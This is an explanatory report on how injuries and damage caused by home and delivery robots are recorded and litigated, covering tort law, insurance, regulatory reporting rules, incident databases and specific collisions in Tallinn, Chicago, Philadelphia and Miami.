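# Liability and Incident Records for Home and Service Robots

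## What are home and service robots, and how does an injury become a legal record?

Service robots are robots that do useful work for people, other than factory production. The most common ones vacuum floors, clean swimming pools and mow lawns. Others carry meals along pavements, bring dishes to restaurant tables or patrol shopping centres, and a small but growing number have a roughly human shape. They sometimes hurt people or damage property. What the public learns about an accident depends on whether the injured person goes to a hospital, an insurer, a regulator or a court. Each keeps its own files, most of which are closed to the public.

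### Robots among people without training

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which sets the industry's vocabulary, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy". A machine that a person steers throughout is a "robotic device", not a robot. ISO defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator, typically an arm, that moves on three or more axes and does automated work in an industrial setting. A service robot performs useful tasks for humans or equipment.

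These definitions overlap in some cases. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, Jurkat and colleagues, 2025), the yearbook of a trade body called the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), notes that ISO's 2021 edition dropped a clause that had kept service robots out of industrial automation. The federation therefore counts a wheeled cart that moves pallets around a warehouse as a service robot, although the cart may never come near a member of the public.

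The yearbook also separates consumer robots, such as vacuums and mowers, which anyone can set up and use safely, from professional robots, such as delivery robots, which need a trained operator. The people a delivery robot passes on the pavement have no such training. Müller and colleagues also distinguish between transport robots on closed sites and those in public, which matters more for liability. On a closed site the supplier can expect everyone near the robot to know how to behave safely around it, but in public the robot has to allow for unsafe behaviour from strangers, for instance by slowing down or stopping.

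A workshop of officials, companies and standards bodies in Boston in September 2025 reached a similar view. According to MassRobotics' *Public-Facing Robots in Shared Spaces*, public-facing robots work among people who have not opted in and may not want to deal with them, so the robots must adapt to the people. The summary treats home robots as a separate group, which seems a little too neat, because a robot mower can also encounter people who, unlike its buyer, have not opted in, such as a neighbour's child.

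Nobody knows precisely how many service robots are in use. The International Federation of Robotics publishes the number of robots operating in factories, but for service robots it publishes sales. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the factory total at five million for 2025. Its release on service robots, reprinted as LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), puts 2025 sales at almost 34.2 million consumer robots and almost 250,000 professional ones. The professional total includes 117,500 transport and logistics robots, but the release gives no separate number for those that use pavements. Suppliers also sold about 7,000 humanoids taller than 140 centimetres. The federation says most humanoid applications remain specialised and often need a person at the controls.

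Robots for domestic tasks accounted for 97% of consumer robot sales in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025).

All of these are minimum figures, because the 2026 edition covers a sample of 238 suppliers and the federation does not scale the results up to the whole industry. The sample also changes every year, so totals from different editions are not directly comparable. The 2025 edition recorded about 20.1 million consumer sales for 2024. Comparing the two editions would suggest growth of 70%, but the federation reports 37%. Sales over the two years total at least about 54 million household robots, and the number in use is probably similar or higher. The figures do not include exposure, meaning the hours, trips or crossings needed to calculate an injury rate.

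### Who stands behind a robot

The manufacturer makes the robot or puts its name on it. Suppliers provide the manufacturer with batteries, sensors, motors and navigation software, and a defect may start with any of them. Some firms that sell a robotic service do not build the robot. The federation's executive summary describes many that buy an arm from an industrial robot maker, add other components and write software to connect them.

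The operator runs the robot day to day. A robot vacuum's operator is normally its owner, a private person. A delivery robot's operator is a company, which may also be the manufacturer. In rental arrangements that the industry calls robots-as-a-service, the supplier owns the hardware and the customer pays to use it. A restaurant that rents a serving robot may therefore run a machine that it does not own and whose software it cannot change. The federation counted more than 24,500 robots supplied this way in 2024.

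Many robots also have a remote operator, a person who watches or steers from elsewhere. Robots can depend heavily on this person. *Make Room for Robots*, by Lina Moe and Clinton Andrews in Issues in Science and Technology, describes what happened to Waymo's self-driving taxis in December 2025, when a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights. The cars sent remote staff so many requests to confirm decisions at once that the staff could not keep up, and the cars stopped in the road. Waymo later disclosed nearly 1,600 stoppages. The engineer Philip Koopman called the incident an "operational management failure". On that reading, the fault lay with Waymo as operator, and a search for a defective part would have missed it.

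The remaining two parties are the platform and the bystander. A platform, such as Uber, takes a customer's order and passes it to another firm's robot. A bystander is anyone who is in the robot's way. Bystanders have bought nothing and have no contract with any of the other parties, so their claims must rest on the general law of injuries.

### What an injured person has to prove

That general law is tort law, under which one private party seeks money from another for harm. In the United States it is mostly state law, so it varies, but the main ways to bring a claim are similar across states.

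Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) lists four elements: the defendant owed a duty, breached it, thereby caused the injury, and the injury led to losses that a court can compensate. To decide whether care was reasonable, courts generally weigh the burden of a further precaution against its benefit. This comparison would likely count against a firm that sends a heavy robot through a crowded street at full speed, since slowing down is a small burden.

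A company can also be liable for a worker's negligence when it did nothing wrong itself. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and Open Casebook explains that it is useful because the worker often cannot pay and the employer can. It has two limits. The first is who counts as an employee, an issue LSU Law Center's *Vicarious Liability* raises, and one that is open to dispute if the remote operator works for a contractor. The second is the scope of the job. Geistfeld (2024) discusses a Utah case in which an employer was not liable for an employee's alleged sexual misconduct because it was not the kind of thing the employee was hired to do. By the same reasoning, a delivery firm would probably be liable for a remote operator who caused an injury by not paying attention, but might not be liable for one who drove at a pedestrian out of spite.

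Under strict product liability, the manufacturer of a defective product is liable for the harm it causes, however careful the manufacturer was. The Congressional Research Service traces the doctrine to a 1963 California case, *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, in which a piece of wood flew out of a power tool and struck the user's forehead. The court reasoned that the manufacturer should bear the cost of such injuries because the injured had no means of protecting themselves. Product liability extends beyond buyers to third parties, including bystanders.

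The claimant still has to show a defect, and US law recognises three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design in a particular unit, such as a robot that leaves the factory with a loose brake cable.
- A design defect affects every unit. As Keenan, Graham and Berglund (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, put it, a reasonable alternative design could have limited or removed a foreseeable risk. A robot whose sensors sit too high to detect a small child might qualify.
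- A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a hazard or how to avoid it.

The third kind fits bystanders badly because warnings are written for buyers and users, and a pedestrian won't have read the manual. A pedestrian could still argue that a proper warning would have led the operator to act differently, for example by keeping the robot off steep kerbs.

Strict liability is also less strict than its name suggests. The Congressional Research Service reports that many courts now reserve true strict liability for manufacturing defects and judge design and warnings by something close to negligence. This matters for robots because units of the same model normally run the same software, so a complaint about how a robot behaves will usually be a complaint about design. Such claims cost more to bring because they challenge a whole product line, and the manufacturer has more reason to fight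 them.

### Who pays first

Insurers usually get involved before an injury or damage claim reaches court. Liability insurance pays when somebody else claims against the policyholder. Businesses buy it as a general liability policy, which covers injury and property damage done to others. Property insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, so if a robot vacuum's battery sets fire to a living room, the owner can claim on the home policy without proving that anyone was at fault.

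The insurer may then try to recover the money from whoever caused the fire. This is subrogation, which IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference works, defines as the transfer of the customer's right to recover the loss to the insurer once it has paid. The usual attraction for customers, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2017), is that they pay the deductible (the part of the loss that the policy leaves to them), get the rest quickly and leave the insurer to pursue the claim. Subrogation brings to court some claims that a householder would never have pursued alone. Insurers once filed nearly all such suits in their customers' names, to avoid the stigma of being an insurance company, according to Law360's *Assignability And Equitable Subrogation In Insurance* (2016). A search of old court records for insurers' names will therefore miss many of these cases.

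### One collision, followed to the end

In a hypothetical case, a delivery robot carrying a restaurant order turns a corner and knocks down a 68-year-old woman, who breaks her wrist.

Within seconds of a collision, the operator's servers hold the best evidence: the robot's video and sensor data, and any alert that may have appeared on the remote operator's screen. The hospital records a broken wrist in a confidential file, and whether the file mentions the robot depends on what the patient says and what the nurse types. If police attend, they may write a report that others can request. The city may also learn of the collision if its permit requires the operator to report incidents, but residents will see that report only if the city publishes it.

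The woman can also make a record herself. Moe and Andrews write that by mid-April 2026, more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause Chicago's delivery robots, and over a quarter of them had attached incident reports. These reports include minor events that no official would log. But they come from people who already want the robots gone, and nobody has checked them against the robots' data.

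She then makes a claim by writing to the company whose name is on the robot. That company may be the operator, the manufacturer or the platform, and she has no easy way to tell which. The operator passes her letter to its liability insurer, whose adjuster looks at the video and makes an offer. Her health insurer, which has paid the hospital, may ask to be repaid out of whatever she receives, and none of these letters is public.

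Most claims of this size probably end in a private settlement. The injured person accepts a payment and gives up her right to sue, and often she also agrees not to discuss the case. A lawyer working for a share of the award commonly takes about a third of it, as CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law* notes, and a broken wrist may not justify years of litigation. Settling also lets the operator keep its video out of court. The public record then contains at most a police report.

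If the offer is too low, she sues, and her complaint is the first public document to link a named company's robot to a date, a street corner and an injury. It may name the company operating the robot for its own negligence and for its remote operator's lapse, the manufacturer for a design defect, and perhaps the software supplier and the platform. Their insurers normally aren't named, because she sues the companies they insure. The complaint contains only one side's allegations. The sensor data that could test them passes between the lawyers, often under a confidentiality order. If the parties settle at this stage, the court file will record a dismissal, usually without the sum or the reason.

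A trial produces a public judgment that states who won and any damages awarded, but it may not explain why, since juries seldom give reasons. Written opinions come mainly from judges ruling on disputed points of law, and they may not settle whether the product was defective. The Congressional Research Service illustrates the three kinds of defect with cases about a cigarette lighter, a factory machine and a smoke detector. In all three, the court decided only that the injured side had enough evidence to go before a jury, not that the product was defective.

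Meanwhile, the manufacturer's engineers may have changed the software so that the robot brakes earlier at corners. They can send this change to the whole fleet overnight in a remote update, and no general rule requires them to announce it.

A dangerous battery in a household robot would be handled more publicly. Makers, importers and sellers of consumer products must notify the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours of obtaining information about a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury. A recall may follow, with a public notice of the hazard and an offer of repair, replacement or refund. Lawsuits can also trigger a report under a rule that Congress added in 1990, out of concern that companies were reporting too few hazards. A manufacturer must notify the commission once three suits over death or "grievous" injury from the same product have ended in a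 settlement or a win for the plaintiff within a set two-year period (National Law Review, 2021). That notice goes to the regulator, so the government can learn of a settlement that hasn't been made public.

Probably none of this applies to the delivery robot, because its operator never sold it to consumers. The woman with the broken wrist would learn of the earlier braking only if her lawsuit were still open and her lawyer thought to ask.

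## Who records robot injuries, and what do the records miss?

One evening in spring 2026, a delivery robot rolled into Li Gordon-Washington from behind at a street corner in central Philadelphia. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her*, she kicked it by reflex, and it came at her once or twice more before the traffic light changed and she could walk away. She had only a scratch, but the robot's manufacturer, Avride, says it weighs about 150 pounds (68 kilograms). She tried to report the incident because she worried that a child or a frail person might be hurt more seriously.

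That took about ten phone calls and half a day. Uber's support staff did not seem to know that the robots were running in Philadelphia, where Avride had launched them in March. Avride offered to file a report with its insurer, although she insisted she was not making a claim. The state's Bureau of Consumer Protection told her the incident was "a first" and sent her to the Philadelphia Parking Authority, which regulates Uber and Lyft in the city but not the robots. She also told the mayor's office and her council member. A 311 dispatcher suggested filing a police report to get the robot's video, which struck her as a waste of police time.

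At the federal level, the Consumer Product Safety Commission suggested trying the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates motor vehicles. A NHTSA spokesperson answered that a slow robot travelling mostly on pavements is not a motor vehicle under the agency's statute, and pointed back to state and local authorities. Both answers are defensible. The commission deals with products sold to consumers and NHTSA with vehicles made mainly for roads. A commercial robot on a pavement is neither, so no federal agency keeps track of complaints about delivery robots.

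Pennsylvania requires operators to report incidents to the state's transportation department, PennDOT, within 24 hours, and Avride had reported this one. PennDOT said it was the first official report of its kind in the state. Avride described "minor contact" during a turn that the robot had already begun, and said it had taken measures to make a repeat less likely. Avride does not publish counts of incidents or complaints for the cities where it operates.

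The statute behind the rule, in Justia's *2025 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes* (2025), lets PennDOT require that any accident causing bodily injury, death or property damage be reported to it and to the local police. This presumably includes a scratch, but it excludes incidents in which a robot only blocks a wheelchair user or makes someone jump aside. The statute requires PennDOT to post the authorised companies, its orders and its guidelines on its website, but not accident reports. The state's rules for automated vehicles don't fill these gaps, because Pennsylvania law treats delivery robots as pedestrians and, as PennDOT (2024) explained, excludes them from those rules.

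One provision encourages companies to report accidents honestly. If a company reports an accident itself and was not at fault, PennDOT may not suspend or revoke its authorisation over that accident (FindLaw, *Pennsylvania Statutes Title 75 Pa.C.S.A. Vehicles § 8520. Enforcement*, 2025). However, the company also holds the video that would show who was at fault, which weakens the provision.

### What a hospital sample can detect

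Hospitals record injuries whether or not the robot's operator cooperates. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's main source of injury data is the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which collects emergency-department records from a random sample of hospitals. Coders pick out injuries that involve a consumer product and assign each one up to three product codes. Each case has a statistical weight, roughly the number of similar cases it represents nationwide, and the weights add up to a national estimate.

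In 2024, for example, 77 of the 100 hospitals in CPSC's sample reported, and they recorded 1,617 lawn mower injuries. From these, CPSC estimated 93,027 injuries nationwide, so each recorded case represented about 58 people. The commission gives a standard error of 12%, which implies a 95% range of about 71,000 to 115,000.

The sample is good enough for estimating injuries from mowers in general, but poor for a rare hazard. Suppose 50 people a year go to hospital with injuries from one model of robot mower. If each sampled case stands for 58 people, the sample will contain 0.9 of these cases on average, and there is about a 42% chance that it will contain none.

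Robot injuries that did enter the sample would also be hard to identify. CPSC's *NEISS Product Code Comparability Table* (2023) has one code for vacuum cleaners, in use since 1972, and no separate code for robot vacuums among the household appliances. The 2024 summary puts all lawn mowers in one group and has no robot category. Each record includes a short written description, so researchers can search for the word "robot", but they will find only the cases where someone at the hospital wrote it down. The commission sometimes adds codes for new products, as it did for hoverboards and powered skateboards in 2020. It has also deleted codes for products with few injuries, which suggests that robots would get their own code only after injuring a fair number of people.

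NEISS mainly covers injuries involving consumer products, so it may not capture pedestrians hit by commercial robots. From 2000, an agreement with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) expanded it to other kinds of injury, which might have included a fall over a delivery robot. Carrier Management (2025) reported that this programme was ending in April 2025 because of staff and budget cuts at the CDC.

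The commission plans to replace the system by the start of 2027. It conceded that the old one drew on roughly 70 of more than 5,000 emergency departments, had no hospitals in 14 states and was slow to pick up rare hazards (CPSC, 2026). The new version, NEISS-R, will scan electronic health records at 100 hospitals across all 50 states. According to a law firm's briefing, Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System* (2026), the number of records will grow from about 400,000 a year to roughly 2 million. It is unclear how a modest rise in the number of hospitals would produce five times as many records, so it is hard to judge how much better the new system will capture rare robot injuries. The commission did not mention new product codes in its announcement.

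The plan may be delayed. Two groups of Democratic lawmakers have asked the commission to suspend or pause it over patient privacy, and hospitals can refuse to take part. Under the old system, eight hospitals in the sample that the commission redrew in 2021 have chosen not to continue, according to OMB.report. Foley & Lardner warns that the underlying records are often unverified and that companies may have to find and correct the errors themselves.

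The commission's other public source is SaferProducts.gov, which opened in 2011. Anyone can use it to report harm, or a risk of harm, from a consumer product. The commission sends each report to the manufacturer, which may comment or object. About ten working days later, the commission normally publishes the report without vouching for its accuracy. A report can name the brand and model, so the site is better than NEISS for finding faults in a particular robot vacuum. But its reports cannot be used to estimate injuries nationally, because people choose whether to submit them.

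### Databases built from news reports

Several public databases try to fill these gaps, and they depend heavily on journalists. The longest-running one discussed here is the AI Incident Database, whose editors attach published reports to a numbered record of a single event. Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. An event qualifies if there is an allegation of harm or near harm that probably would not have happened in the same way without the AI system. The editors do not decide whether the allegation is true. A near miss counts only if something independent of the system prevented the harm, such as a worker cutting the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously. An event in which a robot detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't qualify. The rules also exclude routine inconvenience, which covers most complaints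 about blocked pavements.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that uses language models instead of editors. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles into events and passes on those tagged with AI-related concepts. One model discards irrelevant events, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The larger model then classifies each article separately, and the event gets the label that most of its articles received. A third model writes the summary from three of the articles. The OECD does not verify the accuracy of this material. It reports the monitor's output inconsistently, as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

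Two crashes in Chicago in March 2026 show how differently these methods perform. Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* reports that a Serve Robotics robot smashed the glass of a bus shelter on a Sunday, and a robot from a rival, Coco Robotics, smashed the glass of another that Tuesday. The AI Incident Database records the first crash on its *Serve Robotics delivery robot* page and the second on its *sidewalk users* page.

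The OECD monitor also has two entries, but not one for each crash. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026) covers both Chicago crashes. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026) combines Chicago with a similar crash in Valence. The number of entries therefore matches the number of Chicago crashes only by coincidence. The second entry also attributes the damage to failures in the robots' navigation systems, although both companies were still investigating at the time.

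A third entry, OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles*, has a worse error. Its summary lists a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone, but the explanation meant to justify its classification is about humanoid robots and states that no harm has occurred. The software most likely attached the explanation for a different article. The entry also gives no date or street for the cyclist's injury, so a reader cannot use it to check whether the collision happened in Los Angeles or in another city with delivery robots, such as Jersey City.

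Timing causes further errors. The OECD monitor collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events. This is a problem for injuries, because the lawsuit or the company's findings usually arrive months later. Atherton and McGregor instead tell editors to attach later articles and lawsuits to the original record. But using human editors causes delays. A train destroyed a stranded Coco robot in Miami on 15 January 2026, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026) dates from 4 April, 79 days later.

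Human editors also miss cases. In July 2026 the AI Incident Database's page for Serve's robot listed two incidents, the bus shelter and a low-speed collision with a Waymo taxi. It did not list a Chicago man's report that he had needed stitches after tripping over a Serve robot, although the press had covered it. The editors may have filed the report under another heading, or nobody may have submitted the article.

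The Machine Record is a newer register of incidents involving commercial physical robots. It links every claim to a source, keeps copies of some of the pages and lets companies publish a reply. But its automated collection seems to rely partly on the word "robot". For example, its entry *CPSC announced a recall*, from November 2026, covers 101,282 sets of robot-shaped magnetic toys sold on Amazon, which were recalled because children could swallow the magnets. The register labels the case "no harm", so including it would inflate a count of robot recalls but not a count of injuries. All four sources for the entry are news articles, even though the regulator that announced the recall publishes its notices.

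### What operators report and what residents report

Chicago is an unusually good place to test for under-reporting because operators and residents have both been keeping records there. The city requires companies to report any injury involving their robots, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). A Chicago Tribune article carried by Government Technology reports that Coco and Serve told the city of "just a handful" of safety incidents in 2025, over nearly 30,000 miles of pavement. Some of these incidents happened to the robots themselves. One Coco robot ended up in a canal, and three Serve robots were "flipped".

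More than 350 people had filled in the incident field of the residents' petition by 8 December 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). The total passed 900 by mid-February 2026 and later passed 1,000. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* puts the number of robots in the city at about 100, or roughly ten entries per robot.

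The two records count different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the companies are hiding hundreds of accidents. The companies' duty concerns injuries. According to No Sidewalk Bots' campaign page, *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots* (2025), residents write about collisions, obstruction, problems of access and, in some cases, worries about surveillance. The campaign has published example quotes. A proper comparison would sort all the entries by type, remove duplicates and match each alleged collision to the robot's log for that time and place. Without the campaign's entries and the companies' logs, a reader can only say that the true number of collisions is probably larger than a handful and smaller than 1,000.

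The facts of even a single injury can be hard to establish. The man who needed stitches, a 33-year-old from Lincoln Park, said he tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus. Serve's representative said the man "simply walked away" with no visible marks, though the company later processed a claim for him. Robotics & Automation News quotes a resident named Anthony Jonas, who stumbled over a robot, hit his eyelid on its flag and needed stitches. This is probably the same accident, but because one account gives an age and a neighbourhood and the other gives a name, a database built from news articles could easily count two injuries.

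### Compulsory reporting for cars and surgical robots

Self-driving cars and surgical robots have much fuller records, because federal rules compel companies to report. The table sets these rules beside Pennsylvania's.

| | Delivery robots in Pennsylvania | Self-driving cars (NHTSA) | Medical devices (Food and Drug Administration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Operator | Manufacturers and operators | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals |
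| What they report | Injury, death or property damage | Crashes above set thresholds, including any in which the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if repeated |
| Deadline | 24 hours | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for lesser ones (terms of June 2025) | Usually 30 days for manufacturers |
| What the public sees | Nothing that the statute requires | A downloadable table, with some details withheld | Searchable individual reports |

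NHTSA's order, introduced in June 2021, covers any crash in which the automated system was on at any point in the preceding 30 seconds, so a company cannot avoid reporting by handing control to a human just before impact. A similar clause would be useful for delivery robots, which constantly switch between software and remote operators. The data need careful interpretation because two companies may report the same crash, companies can withhold the written description as confidential, and the table includes no mileage. Outside researchers can calculate crash rates for Waymo's cars because Waymo publishes its own mileage.

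Companies also decide what to put in the reports, and NHTSA can penalize them for leaving things out. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving taxi run by Cruise, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) system goes further by covering malfunctions that hurt nobody. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, searched the FDA's public database for reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. They used language-processing software to extract the type of malfunction and the effect on the patient from the written descriptions. They found 10,624 events, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Deaths and injuries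 together stayed at about 83 per 100,000 procedures from 2007 onwards.

About three-quarters of those reports were of malfunctions, and service robots have hardly any comparable records. If a delivery robot fails to detect a sheet of glass but happens to stop in time, Pennsylvania's rule doesn't require a report. A surgical robot's manufacturer would have to report an equivalent fault if a repeat could seriously hurt someone.

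A report to the FDA does not establish that the robot caused the death, hospitals fail to report some events, and the FDA warns against using the reports on their own to calculate rates. The study is also dated. It covered roughly 1.7 million procedures in the United States over 14 years, whereas Intuitive Surgical, the largest manufacturer, counted about 2.7 million worldwide in 2024 alone. Since 2018 the FDA has let manufacturers of many devices combine similar malfunctions into quarterly summaries, so a new count of reports might not be comparable with the study's.

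### Calculating a rate from one injury

Alemzadeh and colleagues could calculate a rate because they knew roughly how many operations surgeons had performed. One of the largest published measures of exposure for delivery robots comes from Starship Technologies, whose robots had made about 200 million road crossings by December 2025, according to Estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership* (2025).

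Suppose that those crossings had produced only one injury, a collision in Tallinn. The observed rate would be 0.5 per 100 million crossings. But one event says little about the underlying rate, since a more dangerous fleet might simply have been lucky. The standard way to allow for luck is to treat injuries as rare, independent events that follow a Poisson distribution. If the expected number of injuries is λ, the probability of seeing one or none is e^(−λ)(1 + λ). The upper 95% bound is the value of λ at which that probability falls to 5%:

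e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.05, which gives λ ≈ 4.74

Dividing 4.74 by 200 million crossings gives an upper bound of about 2.4 injuries per 100 million crossings. The same method would give a bound of about 3.1 for two known injuries and about 8.5 for ten.

The upper limit accounts only for chance. It assumes that every injury was counted, which the Philadelphia case suggests is doubtful. If nine more people had been hurt and had settled privately or never complained, the actual rate would be 5 per 100 million, twice the upper limit. Correcting for this requires an independent estimate of how many injuries go unreported.

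The choice of exposure measure also matters. Crossings are a sensible measure of exposure to traffic, but people also trip over robots in the middle of a pavement, and miles travelled or pedestrians passed would be better measures for that risk. Chicago's figures are in miles. If "a handful" means five, the operators there reported about one incident every 6,000 miles. That rate looks far worse than Starship's record, but the two are hard to compare because the Chicago count includes the robot in the canal.

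## What harm have delivery robots done?

The Tallinn collision in that calculation hurt up to nine passengers on a city bus when the driver braked hard to avoid the robot. Elsewhere, delivery robots have smashed glass, blocked wheelchair users and broken down on a railway line. These incidents have such different causes that a remedy for one would often not prevent another.

### A misread signal in Tallinn

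At about 6 p.m. on Monday 26 October 2026, a robot reached the pedestrian crossing at Luise and Tehnika streets in Tallinn. Kaper (2026), in *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, writes that it belonged to Bolt, a ride-hailing and delivery platform. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* also calls it a Bolt robot but names Starship as its operator, so an injured passenger would have at least two companies to contact.

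A delivery robot entered a crossing against a red light and collided with a bus, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The municipal bus company, Tallinn Transport, said that the driver and other road users had noticed the robot approaching. The driver braked sharply and standing passengers fell, but the bus still hit the robot. An onboard camera filmed the robot being pushed across the road.

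The reported number of injuries from a collision between a bus and a delivery robot in Tallinn changed as the story was retold. Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, reported several injuries for ERR, Estonia's public broadcaster. Tallinn Transport's figure was "up to nine". Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, later told American readers "at least nine". The Machine Record classes the injuries as minor, but its entry is based on four articles and no medical records.

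The nine passengers should count as one event in an injury rate because they fell together. Counting each person would give 4.5 injuries per 100 million crossings, a figure that would depend heavily on how many people happened to be standing on one bus.

Pepe Aaviksoo, who runs Starship's operations, blamed the lighting and the layout of the junction. It was dark, and an illuminated advertisement stood behind the traffic light. Accounts differ on which signals lined up. The Machine Record says that the pedestrian and vehicle signals did, which would suggest that the software treated a green light for vehicles as its own. *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Aaviksoo as saying that the bus and vehicle signals lined up. It adds that the robot's light sensor had not worked properly and that Starship would fix it.

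Whether the cause was a confusing scene or a faulty sensor would matter in a claim. A sensor failure might affect only one robot, but if the software cannot read a pedestrian signal in front of a lit advertisement, every robot running that software has the same weakness. Aaviksoo said that "exceptional situations do occur", but lit advertisements are normal in Tallinn, as is darkness at 6 p.m. for much of the winter.

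His explanation, as reported, also covers only the signal. A pedestrian who misreads a light will usually still stop for a bus. The reason the robot didn't stop is at least as important, because a robot that reliably yielded to large moving vehicles could misread a signal without hurting anybody.

Accounts also differ on what the robot did next. Tallinn Transport said that it left before the police arrived, and one of its officials told ERR that it "fled, if you can put it that way". Wilkins writes that it carried on with its delivery. Starship denies that it fled, but reports of the company's account differ. According to IT之家, the robot stayed for about ten minutes and then contacted a support team, which moved it off the road. According to The Machine Record, Starship said that telemetry, the data that the robot sends back to the company, showed that it went to a safe spot beside the road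 and stayed there for several minutes.

Starship's account and the bus company's main allegation could both be true, because the robot could have waited ten minutes and still left before the police arrived. Tallinn Transport said that leaving an accident without meeting a participant's legal obligations may be an offence. A robot cannot check on injured passengers or give a statement, so Starship's staff would have to carry out any such duties. Whether the staff contacted the driver or the police probably matters more than where the robot was parked.

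Andrei Novikov, a member of Tallinn Transport's board, said the day after the crash that the police would have to establish what happened and why the robot drove away. The newest source in The Machine Record's entry dates from 8 November, and the entry has no links to regulator or court documents and no mention of a police finding. Starship routed its robots around the junction while it investigated.

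Another crash in Tallinn, in July 2026, was easier to attribute. A remotely driven taxi stopped at a red light, then went through the junction and hit a vehicle in a bus lane. Under Estonian law, the remote operator counts as the driver and bears full responsibility, according to IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas*. There is no equivalent person to blame when software is driving. The taxi company, Bliq, said its systems had worked normally and blamed human error.

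Tallinn had an earlier collision between a robot and a bus in April 2020, when a delivery robot struck the right wheel of a route 24 bus as it turned a corner in the Mustamäe district. No one was injured.

### Glass in Chicago, a railway line in Miami

The robots that broke two Chicago bus shelters in March 2026 had failed to detect the glass, a known difficulty for robots. Cameras see through a clean pane, and most of the laser pulses that lidar sensors use to measure distance pass through it or bounce off at an angle. Ultrasonic sensors do better because glass reflects sound.

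A later software change made robots slow down near bus shelters. This should reduce the damage from a collision, but it does not make glass easier to detect and would not help with a glass door or a shop window. It also requires an accurate map of the shelters.

The two robots came from rival companies, so a fault in one unit is unlikely to explain both crashes. A weakness common to this type of robot is more likely, which in American law points towards a design defect claim. The reported damage was to property, but people wait in bus shelters, so it was partly luck that no one was hurt.

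On 15 January 2026, a train in Miami destroyed a Coco delivery robot that had stopped on the line because of a hardware failure. No injuries were reported. Public level crossings in the United States have a blue sign with a telephone number for reporting obstructions to the railway. A remote operator who knew that the robot was stuck could have called that number, although whether the call would have helped depends on how much time there was before the train arrived.

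In December 2018 a delivery robot caught fire at the University of California, Berkeley. Its operator, Kiwi, said a worker had installed a defective battery by mistake. A bystander injured in a fire like this could allege ordinary negligence by an employee without making any claim about the robot's software.

### Robots in the way

Robots can also do harm by standing still. In September 2025 a man on a mobility scooter filmed a Serve robot getting in his way on a pavement in West Hollywood, California. His video spread widely, partly because the problem was easy to see. Two pedestrians who meet head-on can usually get past each other with a glance or a step sideways, but a scooter user has less room to manoeuvre and cannot tell which way the robot will go.

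A more dangerous case occurred earlier, in October 2019. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when she found a Starship robot stopped on the ramp at the far kerb. She wrote in CityLab the following month that the light changed while she was still in the road, and that she had to force her chair up over the kerb. The university suspended the robots' trial.

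A robot that is waiting or unsure usually stops for safety, but if it stops on a dropped kerb, it can leave a wheelchair user stuck in traffic. Designers therefore have to treat some places as unsuitable for waiting, even if the robot itself would be safe there.

A robot's width causes a similar problem away from crossings. If a robot 60 centimetres wide stops at the very edge of a pavement 1.5 metres wide, it leaves a gap of 90 centimetres, slightly less than the 36 inches (about 91 centimetres) that US federal standards require for an accessible route. A signpost or café table in that gap would block it.

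Ackerman was not physically injured, so most incident counts would leave out her experience. Disabled residents are best placed to report obstruction, but they may change their route instead of complaining.

Only a few public accounts describe delivery robots making direct contact with pedestrians. They include the bump in Philadelphia, the disputed fall in Chicago's Lincoln Park, and more serious injuries alleged in Arizona and Jersey City.

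### What people do to robots

People have also harmed delivery robots. The Chicago operators' incident reports for 2025 included three Serve robots that people had flipped over. In 2023, 404 Media reported that two men had tried to steal a Serve robot in Los Angeles and that the company gave its video to the police. Both men were convicted.

Operators have good reason to record vandalism, since they lose equipment and food to it. But when a company combines vandalism and pedestrian injuries into one total of "safety incidents", the total is hard to use. A city needs separate counts to judge whether pedestrians are safe.

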